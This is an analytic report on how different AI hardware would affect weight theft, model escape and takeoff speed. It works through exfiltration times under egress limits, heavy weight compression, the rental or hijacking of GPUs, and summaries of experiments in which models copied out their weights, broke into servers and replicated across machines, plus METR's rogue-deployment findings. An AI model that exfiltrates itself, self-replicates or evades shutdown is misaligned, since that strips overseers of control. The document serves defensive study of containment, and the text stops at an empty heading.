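# How the choice of AI hardware would affect takeoff speed and containment

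## The question and the kinds of hardware

The hardware that runs an advanced AI system partly determines whether people could steal the system, whether it could copy itself beyond its developer's control, and how quickly AI could improve. Today's large models are digital. What a model has learned is stored in a file of numbers, and anyone with that file, the right software and enough computing hardware can run an exact copy. Brains have no equivalent file. An experienced surgeon can train a younger one over several years but can't copy the skill directly into the younger surgeon's brain.

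Geoffrey Hinton, in *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, points out that engineers could build computers whose learned knowledge would die with the machine, as a brain's does. Other designs fall between these computers and models stored as files, including chips with one model wired permanently into their circuits. Moving from today's chips to any of these designs could change how a model spreads and how quickly its successors arrive.

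### What a model is and what running one involves

Modern AI models are neural networks, which pass data through layers of simple connected units. A weight is the strength of one connection, and training sets the weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) explains that an algorithm adjusts them when the model makes mistakes, over billions or trillions of examples. The main stage of training runs for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, and developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Inference is the use of the trained model to produce output. The weights normally stay fixed during inference, so a copy of them carries much of the value of the work of developing the model.

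Language models read and write in tokens, each a word or part of a word. Engineers usually give a model's size as its number of parameters, nearly all of which are weights, and the memory it needs follows directly:

memory in bytes = number of weights × bits per weight ÷ 8

Storing the weights of GPT-3, an early OpenAI model with 175 billion parameters, takes 350 gigabytes (GB) at 16 bits per weight. Llama 3 70B, whose weights Meta has published, takes 140 GB. Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits, and at 4 bits the Llama model takes 35 GB. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026) reports that one common method reduces weights to three or four bits with minimal loss of accuracy, and takes only a few hours of chip time for a model of GPT-3's size. *Physical Foundation Models* (Wright, Wang and colleagues, 2026) puts today's largest models at around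 a trillion parameters, which means about 2,000 GB at 16 bits and 500 GB at 4.

Running a large model is mostly a matter of moving those weights from memory to the units that do the arithmetic. The processor works through a user's prompt in parallel, which keeps the arithmetic units busy. It then produces the answer one token at a time, and for each token it has to fetch the weights again, use them once and move on. Ma and Patterson (2026), in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*, call this token-by-token stage inherently memory-bound. The usual estimate of the time per token is

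t ≈ (W + K) / B

where W is the size of the weights, K is the size of the cache (stored intermediate results for the text so far) and B is the memory bandwidth, the rate at which data can reach the processor. Take Llama 3 8B, with 16 GB of weights and about half a gigabyte of cache for a text of some 4,000 tokens. On Nvidia's H100 chip, which has a bandwidth of 3,350 GB per second, the estimate comes to about 5 milliseconds, or 200 tokens a second.

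Real chips fall short of this. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) compares four Nvidia chips running three models of about this size for a single user. The slow L4 reached roughly 81% of its peak bandwidth and the H100 only 27%, so the H100 was less than four times as fast despite having eleven times the peak bandwidth. The formula therefore gives a lower bound on the time. Large services also reduce the problem by generating tokens for many users at once, so that one fetch of the weights serves all of them. Mixture-of-experts models use only a fraction of their weights for each token, though all the weights must stay in memory.

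Moving data between memory and the processor takes energy as well as time. Patel and Singh give 1,300 to 2,600 picojoules for fetching 64 bits from a separate memory chip, compared with a few picojoules for an arithmetic operation on the processor. Memory bandwidth has also fallen further behind arithmetic speed. Ma and Patterson note that the arithmetic speed of Nvidia's chips rose 80-fold between 2012 and 2022, while their memory bandwidth rose 17-fold. Much of the variety in AI hardware comes from attempts to reduce or eliminate the distance between memory and arithmetic, and these attempts store the weights in quite different places.

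### Five kinds of hardware

Graphics processing units (GPUs) and similar accelerators, such as Google's tensor processing units (TPUs) and Amazon's Trainium chips, keep a model's weights in high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacked memory chips mounted beside the processor. Nvidia's B200 and Google's Ironwood TPU each have 192 GB of it. The weights of a trillion-parameter model at 16 bits would take up eleven such chips, leaving little room for the cache. The memory is rewritable, so the same machine can switch between models. Patel and Singh cite an estimate that GPUs bring in roughly 80% of revenue from AI accelerators.

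Chipmakers normally cut a silicon wafer into many chips. A wafer-scale engine is a single processor made from the whole wafer, with its memory spread among its computing cores. The WSE-3, from the American company Cerebras, has 900,000 cores and 44 GB of on-chip memory, with a combined bandwidth about 6,000 times the H100's. That memory can hold 22 billion weights at 16 bits each, or 88 billion at 4 bits. Larger models need external memory, which, according to Ma and Patterson, Cerebras had to add after language models outgrew the wafer's memory. The weights are still ordinary digital numbers that the operator can replace.

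The manufacturer of a hardwired chip builds one model's weights into the circuitry, and the owner cannot later replace them with another model's. The Toronto start-up Taalas has made such a chip, the HC1, which contains Llama 3.1 8B. According to Wright and colleagues, the HC1 reportedly generates around 10,000 tokens a second for each user, roughly ten times as many as a GPU running the same model, and uses about a tenth of the power. They add that the cache still has to move in and out of memory, because it changes with every conversation. Park Ji-eun (2026) reported for the Korean news site iNews24 that the chip company AMD completed its purchase of Taalas on 17 November 2026, in a deal worth about $2.9 billion. Up to $1.4 billion of that depends on later conditions.

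Programmable analog chips store each weight as a physical quantity, often the electrical conductance of a tiny device in a grid. The inputs arrive as voltages. Each device passes a current equal to its voltage times its conductance, and the currents add up along a shared wire, so that the current on wire j is

I_j = Σ_i G_ij V_i

where G_ij is the conductance that links input i to wire j, and V_i is the voltage on input i. This sum is the basic operation of a neural network, and the grid performs it where the weights are, with no fetching. Engineers can train a model on ordinary computers and write the resulting values into the grid. Wright and colleagues put the largest grids of this programmable resistive type at about a million weights, with fewer than 100 million on a chip that combines several. At that density even an 8-billion-parameter model would need more than 80 chips. Accurate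 writing has also been a long-standing difficulty.

Neuromorphic chips, which can be digital or analog, are modeled on nervous systems and often signal with brief spikes. *Emerging Threats and Countermeasures in Neuromorphic Systems* (2026) surveys attacks on such hardware, from individual devices and memory arrays to complete systems that compute inside their memory. Some experimental machines, similar to the analog chips, learn on the device itself. Their training adjusts one physical device until it gives good answers, and the result may depend on quirks that no other device shares. Patel and Singh regard neuromorphic computing as promising but not ready for production at the scale of leading models.

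| Hardware | Where the weights are | How they get there |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs, TPUs and similar chips | High-bandwidth memory beside the processor | Loaded from a file |
| Wafer-scale engines | Memory on the wafer, plus external memory for larger models | Loaded from a file |
| Hardwired chips | The circuitry | Built in during manufacture |
| Programmable analog chips | Conductances or other physical quantities | Written, with some error, from a file |
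| Neuromorphic and self-trained devices | Digital memory or the physical state of the device | Loaded from a file or learned on the device |

The categories overlap. A digital neuromorphic chip can store its weights as ordinary numbers, which for this report's purposes makes it more like a GPU than like a machine that has trained itself. Wright and colleagues propose carrying out a model's computation with light in a block of nanostructured glass, which would be both analog and hardwired.

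### Takeoff speed and containability

Takeoff speed is how fast AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) traces the definition in clock time to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. He calls a takeoff slow if it lasts decades or centuries, moderate if it lasts months or years, and fast if it lasts minutes to days. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, uses economic growth instead. He calls takeoff slow if output doubles over a four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. The two measures can diverge when systems improve rapidly inside a laboratory that has not yet released them. Clock time is more useful here because hardware can affect what happens inside the laboratory well before it affects the economy.

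Forecasters disagree about how fast takeoff would be. Some expect continuous, visible improvement over years, and others expect a feedback loop in which AI automates AI research and compresses years of progress into months or weeks. A third group expects shortages of hardware, data or theoretical insight to hold progress back for a decade or more. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) cites an estimate by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that if nothing slows development, 1.5 years would pass between AI that fully automates software engineering and AI that dominates top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Major vendors now release new accelerators about once a year, so a takeoff of that length would span only one or two generations of hardware and would have to rely heavily on chips that already existed or were in production. Researchers call a stock of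 existing hardware that a new AI system could use at once a hardware overhang.

Containability is the degree to which people can keep an AI system on authorised machines and stop it if necessary. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts Bengio and colleagues' definition of loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". Its response plan depends on the distinction between those two outcomes. The number of machines that can run a system, and who owns them, presumably affect how difficult it would be to regain control.

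### Three threats

The most familiar way for containment to fail is theft by people, in which outsiders or employees take the weights and run the model themselves or pass it on. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) counts nation-states among the attackers, and warns that current protections, such as isolated regions of memory on ordinary processors, offer some security but could not be relied on against a sustained attack by a state. It proposes a "secure weight module", a tamper-resistant device that would store the weights and carry out all the computation inside its own boundary. A state that stole a model might well have its own data centres, and engineers who could spend months getting the model to work. Publication would make matters worse because, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a model's risks spread internationally and irreversibly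 once its weights are public.

In an escape, the model itself sends its weights to outside machines and starts running there. Both theft and escape involve exfiltration, the unauthorised removal of weights, but an escaping model has a harder task afterwards because it has no data centre ready to run it. It must rent machines or break into them, install software and keep running undetected, so it depends on hardware that other people already own and have connected to a network. Experimenters have tested parts of this sequence with current models on ordinary computers.

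Misuse of the developer's own machines requires no exfiltration. For example, a model working inside the company could start extra copies of itself on the company's chips or tamper with the research on its successor, and a person with access could direct it to do either. The Singapore Consensus notes that developers use AI to automate major parts of their safety work and oversight, so the opportunity for such misuse already exists. Its priorities include ways to verify that an AI system supervising other AI is trustworthy. Hardware that made weights impossible to copy would not in itself prevent such misuse, because the model would already be on the machines it needed.

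### Four questions for each kind of hardware

Kinds of hardware may differ in how easily someone can read out what a model has learned. On an ordinary GPU server, software with sufficient access can copy the weights from memory to a disk without error. Other hardware might require a laboratory, and the measurements might be inexact. The difficulty also depends on who is trying, because a foreign intelligence service may own a good microscope while an escaping model may have only software. Distillation requires no access to the weights, because it trains a new model to imitate the outputs of an existing one, though the imitation may be incomplete.

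The hardware affects how easily a model's learned state can be moved. For a digital model, this depends on the file size and the connection speed. A 500 GB file takes a little over an hour to send over a one-gigabit-per-second link. If the data centre capped outgoing data at 10 GB a day (an egress limit), the same file would take 50 days. Where the weights are part of a physical object, somebody may have to carry the object.

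Weights that reach a new machine intact can still be useless there if the machine lacks the right software, uses different number formats or differs physically from the original. Engineers can also create this obstacle on purpose. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) describes designs that tie the weights to the fingerprint of one particular chip, so that the files can circulate freely but work properly only on that chip. A thief could then read and move the weights without getting a working model.

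Amazon's Project Rainier, a cluster that trains and serves Anthropic's Claude models, has roughly 500,000 Trainium2 chips with 96 GB of memory each. A trillion-parameter model at 8 bits per weight would occupy eleven chips, so the cluster has enough memory for about 45,000 copies. The practical number would be lower because each copy also needs memory for its cache and the chips are also used for other work. For takeoff speed, the relevant hardware is whatever a developer could use for a new system immediately. An escaping model would need machines outside the developer's control that could run its weights.

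## How a model is copied and run on other machines today

A model that runs on ordinary GPUs can spread in four steps. Someone, or the model itself, obtains the weights, moves them elsewhere, finds machines with enough memory to run them and, to spread the model further, repeats the process from there. Engineers do the first three steps every day for legitimate reasons, mostly with free software. Other hardware would make a model easier to contain only if it made at least one of these steps harder.

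### Obtaining the weights

Many capable models can be copied without theft because their developers publish the weights. For example, anyone can download many of Alibaba's Qwen models. OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their leading models on servers and send customers only the output. Those servers must hold the weights in a form the chips can use, so an intruder who controls a server's software can usually copy them, unless the hardware decrypts them only inside a protected boundary.

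In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) assume that this first break-in has succeeded. Their imagined intruder can read the unencrypted weights on a server that runs the model, but isn't an employee who could walk out with a drive. They calculate how hard it would then be to get a very large file out over a network that the defender is watching.

A model might also try to copy out its own weights, though the evidence for this comes mostly from contrived situations. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov et al., 2026) cites an experiment on Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, which researchers had trained on documents about a plan to make it comply with harmful requests. The model copied out its weights in 35% to 80% of trials, compared with 0.5% in the control condition. The paper also reports that the UK AI Security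 Institute has seen no spontaneous attempts at self-replication in its evaluations, although scores on its tests of that ability rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025.

### Moving them

The time a transfer takes is

T = M ÷ (c × R)

where M is the size of the weights, c is the compression ratio (a ratio of 16 means a file one-sixteenth the size) and R is the rate at which data can leave. Brown and colleagues work with a model of the size they assume for GPT-4, which has 1.8 trillion weights at 16 bits each, or 3,600 GB. Over a link that carries one gigabit per second, an uncompressed copy would be out in eight hours.

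An egress limit, which the developer sets close to what customers need, lowers R. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) explain in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* that this defence is appealing because it works however the intruder got in. If only 10 GB has left over the network, nobody has taken more than 10 GB of weights that way, though someone could still carry the weights out on a physical drive.

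For the same 3,600 GB model, the formula gives these times:

| Data the intruder can send per day | No compression | 14 times smaller | 32 times smaller |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,800 GB (a full one-gigabit link) | 8 hours | 34 minutes | 15 minutes |
| 31 GB | 118 days | 8 days | 4 days |
| 10 GB | 360 days | 26 days | 11 days |
| 0.6 GB | 16 years | 14 months | 6 months |

The rates of 0.6 GB and 31 GB follow from Brown and colleagues' upper assumptions about how much an intruder could take from a large chatbot service without the operator noticing. The lower rate is for a service that returns only text, and the higher one is for a service that also returns images. If the service also produced half an hour of speech per user per day, the rate would rise to about 600 GB, and an intruder could take the whole uncompressed model in six days. An egress limit therefore protects a text-only service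 much better than one that sends out sound and video, which has far more ordinary traffic.

A slower theft gives the defender more chances to catch it. If the chance of detection is p per day, the intruder has a (1 − p)^T chance of finishing a theft that takes T days. Brown and colleagues set p at 0.1%. At 0.6 GB a day, the intruder would have a 0.25% chance of getting an uncompressed copy out, and an 83% chance with 32-fold compression. The 83% figure depends heavily on p, and would fall to about 15% if p were 1%. They acknowledge that their model leaves out any rise in the chance of detection as the intruder becomes more active.

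#### How far weights can shrink

The compression ratios in the table are higher than those developers generally use. Developers usually stop at about 4 bits per weight because the compressed model has to run quickly and well without further repair. A thief can compress the model much more, accepting severe damage and repairing it later.

Brown and colleagues divided the weights of each layer into small groups and replaced each group with the closest entry in a short list of typical patterns. They then compressed the remaining error in the same way, up to four times. To recover the model, they rebuilt approximate weights from the lists and trained the result further on ordinary text. They compressed Qwen2-1.5B, which has 1.5 billion weights, to 1.15 bits per weight. After further training on a billion tokens, about 0.01% of the original training data, the model scored 54.9% on MMLU, a broad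 multiple-choice test of knowledge, against 56.5% for the original. A model with random weights and the same further training scored 25.6%, about the same as guessing, so the knowledge had survived in the compressed file.

The paper calls this 16-fold compression, though going from 16 bits per weight to 1.15 is closer to 14-fold. The larger Qwen2-7B did worse. Its score fell from 70.5% to 48.5% at about 1.5 bits per weight, although it had only 50 million tokens of repair training, a twentieth of what the smaller model had. The 32-fold ratio would mean half a bit per weight, and the nearest result is a score of 48.4% for the smaller model at 0.58 bits. The 160-fold figure for Llama 3 70B is based only on how closely the rebuilt weights matched the originals, and nobody tested the rebuilt model's performance. The measurements suggest that larger models compress more easily, but none of the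 experiments used a model anywhere near a trillion weights.

If the developer already serves the model at 4 bits, the intruder finds a 900 GB file, and counting the reduction to 4 bits again would overstate how much the file can still shrink. Going from 4 bits to 1.15 makes it only about 3.5 times smaller.

Repairing the damage from compression through further training would be harder for an escaping model than for a state that stole the weights. By the usual rule of six operations per weight per token, training a 1.8-trillion-weight model on a billion tokens would take around 10^22 operations, or roughly 7,500 hours on one H100. That would cost a state very little. But ordinary training methods need about 16 bytes of memory per weight, which would take some 360 GPUs with 80 GB each. An escaping model that had compressed itself this heavily would therefore need a small training cluster before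 it could function properly. Nobody knows whether a billion tokens would be enough for a model of that size.

Defences that act on the weights have had mixed results. Brown and colleagues trained a model so that its weights would be harder to compress, but they became only 3% to 10% harder to compress. A hidden watermark that records where and when a copy was taken worked better. It took a tenth of a second to compute and survived a short period of further training, though they didn't test it against someone trying to remove it. The watermark would help investigators trace a stolen model but would not stop the theft.

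#### How far text can shrink

Rinberg and colleagues consider how a defender could tighten the cap. It has to leave room for customers' answers, so it can be lower if those answers take up less data. Brown and colleagues assume that a typical user reads ten pages a day, or about 30 kilobytes, so a daily cap of 10 GB would serve roughly 330,000 people. If the text were shrunk to a tenth of its size, the same cap would serve more than three million.

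Language models are good at this kind of compression because they predict text. If the sender and the receiver run the same model, the sender only has to send enough data to correct the model's predictions, and a predictable word takes almost none. On a collection of real chatbot conversations, a standard compression program reduced the text to 77% of its size, measured in the bits needed to list its tokens. A general language model reduced it to 18%, and versions of that model adapted to particular topics reduced it to 9%, with no loss. Asking the model to rewrite its answers more briefly before compressing them reduced mathematics answers to between 3% and 4%.

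The most extreme scheme lets the strong model send only "yes" or "no". A weaker model outside the protected area drafts an answer and asks ten questions about it, so the strong model's replies total ten bits. On problems that the strong model could solve and the weak one could not, the weak model got between 7% and 72% right with this help, depending on the test. Much of that came from the weak model checking its own work. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, it solved 23% of such problems with the strong model's replies and 19% when it answered its own questions. A developer that sold access to its best model this way would give up most of what customers pay for.

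Rinberg and colleagues argue that caps can be tighter because weights are generally harder to compress than text, though they acknowledge that researchers are also working on compressing weights. In the published figures, the difference is smaller than this suggests. At 1.15 bits per weight, weights shrink to 7% of their 16-bit size, slightly better than the 9% for text compressed without loss but worse than the 3% to 4% for rewritten text. If defender and thief both shrink their data about tenfold, the theft takes as many days as it would without compression. The defender has the advantage if the model is already at 4 bits, if customers will accept rewritten answers, or if few people use the model, as with a new model that a company has so far kept for its own staff.

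The scheme also depends on hardware, because the two copies of the compressing model must produce exactly the same predictions. Small differences in arithmetic between chips, or even between batches of work on one chip, can make the text impossible to decode. Distillation also remains possible, and better compression would help it by fitting more answers under the cap.

### Finding machines with enough memory

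Compressing a model for transfer doesn't reduce the memory needed to run it, because the receiver has to rebuild the weights first. Three trillion weights at 4 bits each take 1.5 terabytes. Holding the weights alone requires 19 GPUs with 80 GB of memory each, or 47 consumer graphics cards with 32 GB each. The cache for each conversation requires additional memory.

| Weights | Memory at 4 bits | GPUs of 80 GB | Consumer cards of 32 GB |
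|---|---|---|---|
| 27 billion | 13.5 GB | 1 | 1 |
| 122 billion | 61 GB | 1 | 2 |
| 1 trillion | 500 GB | 7 | 16 |
| 3 trillion | 1,500 GB | 19 | 47 |

The chips also need fast links, because a model spread over several chips passes intermediate results between them for every token it produces. The links inside a data centre are fast enough for this, but 47 gaming computers in 47 homes would spend most of their time waiting for data from one another. For the largest models, a suitable machine is therefore a group of servers in one place, and the owners of such groups tend to know what their equipment is doing.

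#### How many AI chips there are and who owns them

The research group Epoch AI estimates the world's stock of AI chips from company accounts and analysts' reports. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reported the total in January as more than 15 million H100-equivalents, drawing over 10 gigawatts. H100-equivalents measure speed, so a chip that performs 2.3 times as many 8-bit operations per second as Nvidia's H100 counts as 2.3. The number of physical chips is therefore different. The stock has certainly grown since January.

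Epoch AI counts data-centre chips from Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon and Huawei, which it believes cover the vast majority of the world's dedicated AI computing power. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of it at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Google is the largest owner. Epoch AI's *Who owns the world’s compute?* puts its share at around 25%, about three quarters of it in Google's own TPUs, while the other four rely mainly on Nvidia. Combining these figures gives a rough map:

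| Owner | Share of world total | H100-equivalents | Main chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 25% | 3.8 million | TPUs (about 2.8 million), Nvidia GPUs |
| Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle | 46% | 6.9 million | Mostly Nvidia GPUs |
| Everyone else | 29% | 4.4 million | Mixed |

The last row includes Chinese companies, smaller cloud providers, some AI developers and a large remainder that Epoch can't attribute to anyone. It excludes chips smuggled into China, and the whole table excludes consumer graphics cards.

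The companies that use AI chips often don't own them. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic rent the vast majority of the chips they use, mostly from the big cloud companies. Someone who stole a model could also rent chips to run it. Air and colleagues give a price of $5 to $8 an hour for two H100s. At that price, the 19 H100s needed for a three-trillion-weight model would cost about $1,100 to $1,800 a day, which a government or a criminal gang could easily pay. An escaped model would first have to get money and an account that satisfied the provider, and the provider could close the account if it learned what was running there.

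#### What an escaped model could reach

A model that broke into servers wouldn't have to pay for them, but it would have fewer to choose from. It would need servers that were reachable from the internet, weakly defended and not closely watched by their owners, with enough GPUs in one place. There seems to be no published count of such servers. Air and colleagues observe that only a small fraction of internet-facing servers have suitable GPUs, and they expect finding machines that are both reachable and vulnerable to be the main bottleneck for a model spreading in the wild.

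A reasonable guess is that break-ins would give an escaped model well under 1% of the world's AI computing power, and perhaps under 0.1% if the model were very large. The number of copies it could run would depend heavily on its size. For example, 0.1% of the world's total is 15,000 H100-equivalents. With 80 GB of memory each, they could hold about 790 copies of a three-trillion-weight model, or 15,000 copies of a model that fits on one GPU. (The 80 GB figure is also roughly right for newer chips. Google's Ironwood has 192 GB and counts as about 2.3 H100s, which makes 83 GB each.) Google's TPUs, nearly a fifth of the total, would be of little use to a model whose software ran only on Nvidia chips, unless somebody ported the software.

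Hardware for small models is much less scarce, and the models are getting better. Puri (2026), in *Small models, big threats*, examined test results for more than 5,000 openly available models and found that the size needed to reach a given score had fallen about tenfold in a year. Models with fewer than 30 billion weights increasingly run on consumer hardware. Puri accepts that some developers tune their models to the tests, so the tenfold figure probably overstates the gain in practical ability. Still, a 27-billion-weight model at 4 bits fits on a single gaming card with memory left over, and Epoch's total does not include gaming cards in private hands.

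A large model that couldn't find enough machines could try to send out a smaller model instead, either an existing one or one it trained by distillation. The escaped system would then be a different and presumably weaker one. It might be capable enough for fraud or break-ins, but if the goal was advanced research, it would lack much of the large model's ability.

### Spreading from machine to machine

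Air and colleagues at Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, have tested the whole sequence. They gave an AI agent (a model with software that lets it run commands) control of one machine and told it to break into a second machine they specified and set up a working copy of a model there. The agent had to copy the weights, install the software that runs them and transfer its own software and instructions. A run counted as a success if the new copy answered questions.

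| Model controlling the agent | Hardware it ran on | Weights it copied | Successes, refusals excluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | One A100 | Its own | 16 of 48 (33%) |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | Two H100s | Its own | 9 of 47 (19%) |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | One A100 | Its own | 4 of 31 (13%) |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | One A100 | Its own | 0 of 25 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic's service | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B's | 29 of 36 (81%) |
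| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI's service | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B's | 12 of 36 (33%) |

The two closed models had no access to their own weights, so their results measure how well they can install a model, not whether Claude or GPT could get out of its developer's data centre. Their scores also aren't strictly comparable with the others, because the Qwen models handed the copying to a second agent while the closed models did everything in one session.

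The results depend heavily on whether refusals are counted. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B refused the task in 77 of 124 runs, so it succeeded in only 7% of all runs. Excluding refusals makes sense when the concern is a person who has removed a model's safety training, which is easy to do once the weights are public. It makes less sense for predicting what the model would do by itself. The samples are also small, so the gap between 33% and 19% could easily be due to chance.

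Progress between versions was clearer. Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, reached 6%. Opus 4.5 reached 16% that November, and Opus 4.6 reached 81% in February 2026.

The stage at which runs failed is more informative about hardware than the overall rates. Qwen3.6-27B started its copying agent 27 times. It found and transferred the weights every time, but got the copy running in only 16 cases. Claude Opus 4.5 obtained the weights in 32 runs, started the model's server in 26 and got answers from it in 6. Air and colleagues attribute many of the Qwen failures to transfers that timed out and agents that ran out of working memory, so better supporting software might fix some of them. Yet even on standard Nvidia chips with popular, well-documented software, the agents failed more often at setting up the model than at copying the file. They would presumably fail at setup more often on an unfamiliar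 machine.

Sometimes an agent skipped the transfer and downloaded the same weights from Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models. Nobody had suggested this, and Opus 4.6 did it most often. An egress limit where a published model is running therefore can't stop the model from being copied to other machines.

#### The three-hop chain

A separate test required copies of the model to make further copies. The team rented four machines from three providers, in Canada, the United States, Finland and India, and gave Qwen3.6-27B one instruction on the first machine. The model broke into the second machine and started a copy of itself there. That copy did the same on the third machine, and the third machine's copy did the same on the fourth, all without human intervention. Making the three copies took 2 hours and 41 minutes, an average of about 54 minutes each.

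The researchers made each destination easy to break into, with a single weakness and none of the defences that a company would normally install. Each already had a suitable GPU (an A100 or an H100), and the next target was always at the same name, so the model never had to search for a machine. In laboratory runs with Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, where the team restarted each stage from a saved copy, success fell from 19% on the first hop to 9% on the second and 6% on the third, although the targets also differed. Multiplying those rates gives about a one in a thousand chance of completing all three hops on the first try.

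An attacker can try again after a failure. A population of copies grows if each copy makes more than one successor, on average, before somebody shuts it down. That takes four attempts at a 33% success rate and 17 at 6%. Air and colleagues report that each replication took 30 to 60 minutes, so at an hour per attempt a copy would need to survive for four to 17 hours. They cite a median of ten days for companies to detect an intrusion. Given those figures, the copies would multiply, provided that they kept finding targets as vulnerable as Palisade's.

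How far a model spread would depend on how many machines it could find and enter. If the number of copies kept doubling every 54 minutes, it would pass 15 million, the world's entire stock of H100-equivalents, in less than 22 hours, but the supply of vulnerable machines would run out long before then. Copying speed would mainly affect how long defenders had to respond.

#### Extra copies on machines the model already uses

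Copies are much easier to make where the model already has permission to run. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 model configurations, mostly from 2024 and 2025. Each agent controlled a service on a computer cluster and was told to keep it available while another program kept shutting parts of it down. In some runs, 18 of the 21 started at least one new instance of themselves. Only seven ever set up a separate deployment that the other program wasn't shrinking, which would have saved the service. Gemini 2.5 Flash made too many copies in 80% of its runs and set up the separate deployment in 20%.

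The instructions all but told the agents to add copies, so the test is weak evidence of what models would do without that prompting. It does show that the agents lacked judgement rather than technical means, since a single command started an instance. Limits on outbound data would not apply, because nothing leaves the cluster.

#### METR's assessments

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, introduced the term "rogue replication" for this danger in 2024. The term refers to AI systems that can acquire and keep the resources they need to operate independently of people, and can evade attempts to shut them down. METR's threat differs from Palisade's experiment because the AI must hold on to its resources, whereas nobody in the experiment was trying to remove the copies.

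OpenAI and Anthropic both listed autonomous replication in their safety policies as a capability that called for safeguards. Air and colleagues recount that both companies later downgraded it. Anthropic reduced it to a checkpoint in October 2024, shortly before METR published its analysis, and dropped it from the relevant thresholds in 2026. OpenAI moved it to a research category, where it no longer delays a release.

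In late 2025, METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and estimated that it had an even chance of completing software tasks that take a skilled person 2 hours and 42 minutes. Using aggressive assumptions, METR projected that this task length would reach 13 hours and 25 minutes by April 2026. It considered rogue replication very unlikely at that level, because a model would have to run complicated operations reliably while police and fraud investigators looked for it, and agents usually do worse in such conditions than in tests. The forecast covered only six months and excluded sudden breakthroughs.

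For METR's next assessment, the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how they used and monitored them. METR asked whether those models could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one but couldn't have made it very robust. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), a company that was actively investigating would have found any rogue deployment of significant size and could have shut it down by making that a high priority.

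A rogue deployment can run inside the developer's own data centre, so this finding bears more on misuse of the company's machines than on escape. METR also found that agents were noticeably weaker at stealth and at anticipating an opponent than at engineering, and an escaped model would need both. METR's access was limited, since the companies could redact private information and withdraw without announcement. METR also left out some unflattering claims that it thought marginal and couldn't firmly support. It expected rogue deployments to become substantially harder to shut down within months, and planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026.

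## Moving models between GPUs, custom chips and wafer-scale engines

Palisade's agents often struggled to run a copied model even on standard Nvidia chips. Moving a model to a different kind of chip takes further work, called porting. The amount of porting work determines whether switching digital hardware would delay a thief or an escaped model by hours or by months.

Kimi K3 is a good test case. The Chinese company Moonshot AI published its weights on 27 July 2026, and engineers have since described how to run them on chips from Nvidia, AMD, Huawei and Cerebras. K3 is a mixture-of-experts model that has 2.8 trillion weights and uses about 104 billion of them for each token.

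### What porting takes

Moving a model to a different chip often starts with converting its weights to a number format the chip supports. Moonshot stores most of Kimi K3's weights in a format called MXFP4, in which each weight is a 4-bit floating-point number and small blocks of weights share a scaling factor. AMD's MI355X chip can multiply these numbers directly, but the older MI325X, which is easier to rent, can't, and the serving software stops with an error. Shakudo's *How We Deployed Kimi K3 on AMD GPUs* (2026) describes a workaround in which the software expands each weight to 16 bits as the model loads, then rounds it to a 4-bit integer, with one scaling factor for every 32 weights. Startup takes about five minutes in total, and the model doesn't need retraining. vLLM Ascend's *Kimi-K3* gives instructions for running another converted version, with 4-bit weights and 8-bit intermediate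 results, on Huawei's Atlas A3 servers.

Engineers also have to write or adapt kernels, the low-level routines that carry out a model's operations on a particular chip. K3 needed many new ones because its design is unusual. LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Kimi K3* (2026) reports that no existing kernel for mixture-of-experts layers worked without changes. The team's first working version produced 44 tokens a second for a single user, and fifteen rounds of tuning, some of them with kernels from Nvidia, raised that to 112. A ported model can therefore run long before it runs fast. Some kernels are also easier to move between chips than others. vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026) says that the free serving program vLLM has specialised kernels for Nvidia's newest chips and portable ones for other configurations.

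K3 is too large for any single GPU, so engineers must decide how to split it. They can give each chip a slice of every layer. All the chips then work on the same token together, but they have to combine their results at each layer. Engineers can also give each chip several whole layers and have it pass its results to the next chip. LMSYS found that a line of eight such stages processed prompts up to 1.7 times as fast as one version of slicing every layer when there were many requests, but was slower with a single request.

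A way of dividing a model across chips that works on one machine may fail on another. In a user's report on Moonshot AI's download page, vLLM put 130 GB of K3's weights on each of sixteen Nvidia H200 chips, which left too little memory for the cache. An even split would have put about 98 GB on each chip. The user suspected that vLLM was copying part of the model onto every chip instead of dividing it. SGLang, the serving program from LMSYS, needed 103 GB per chip and ran.

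The last step is to check the model's answers. LMSYS reran a set of school maths problems after each change to its routines. Dieu and Murthy (2026) write in *Under the Hood* that the cloud company DigitalOcean needed the right hardware, well-tuned software and rigorous verification to offer K3 on its first day.

### Why the same weights can give different answers

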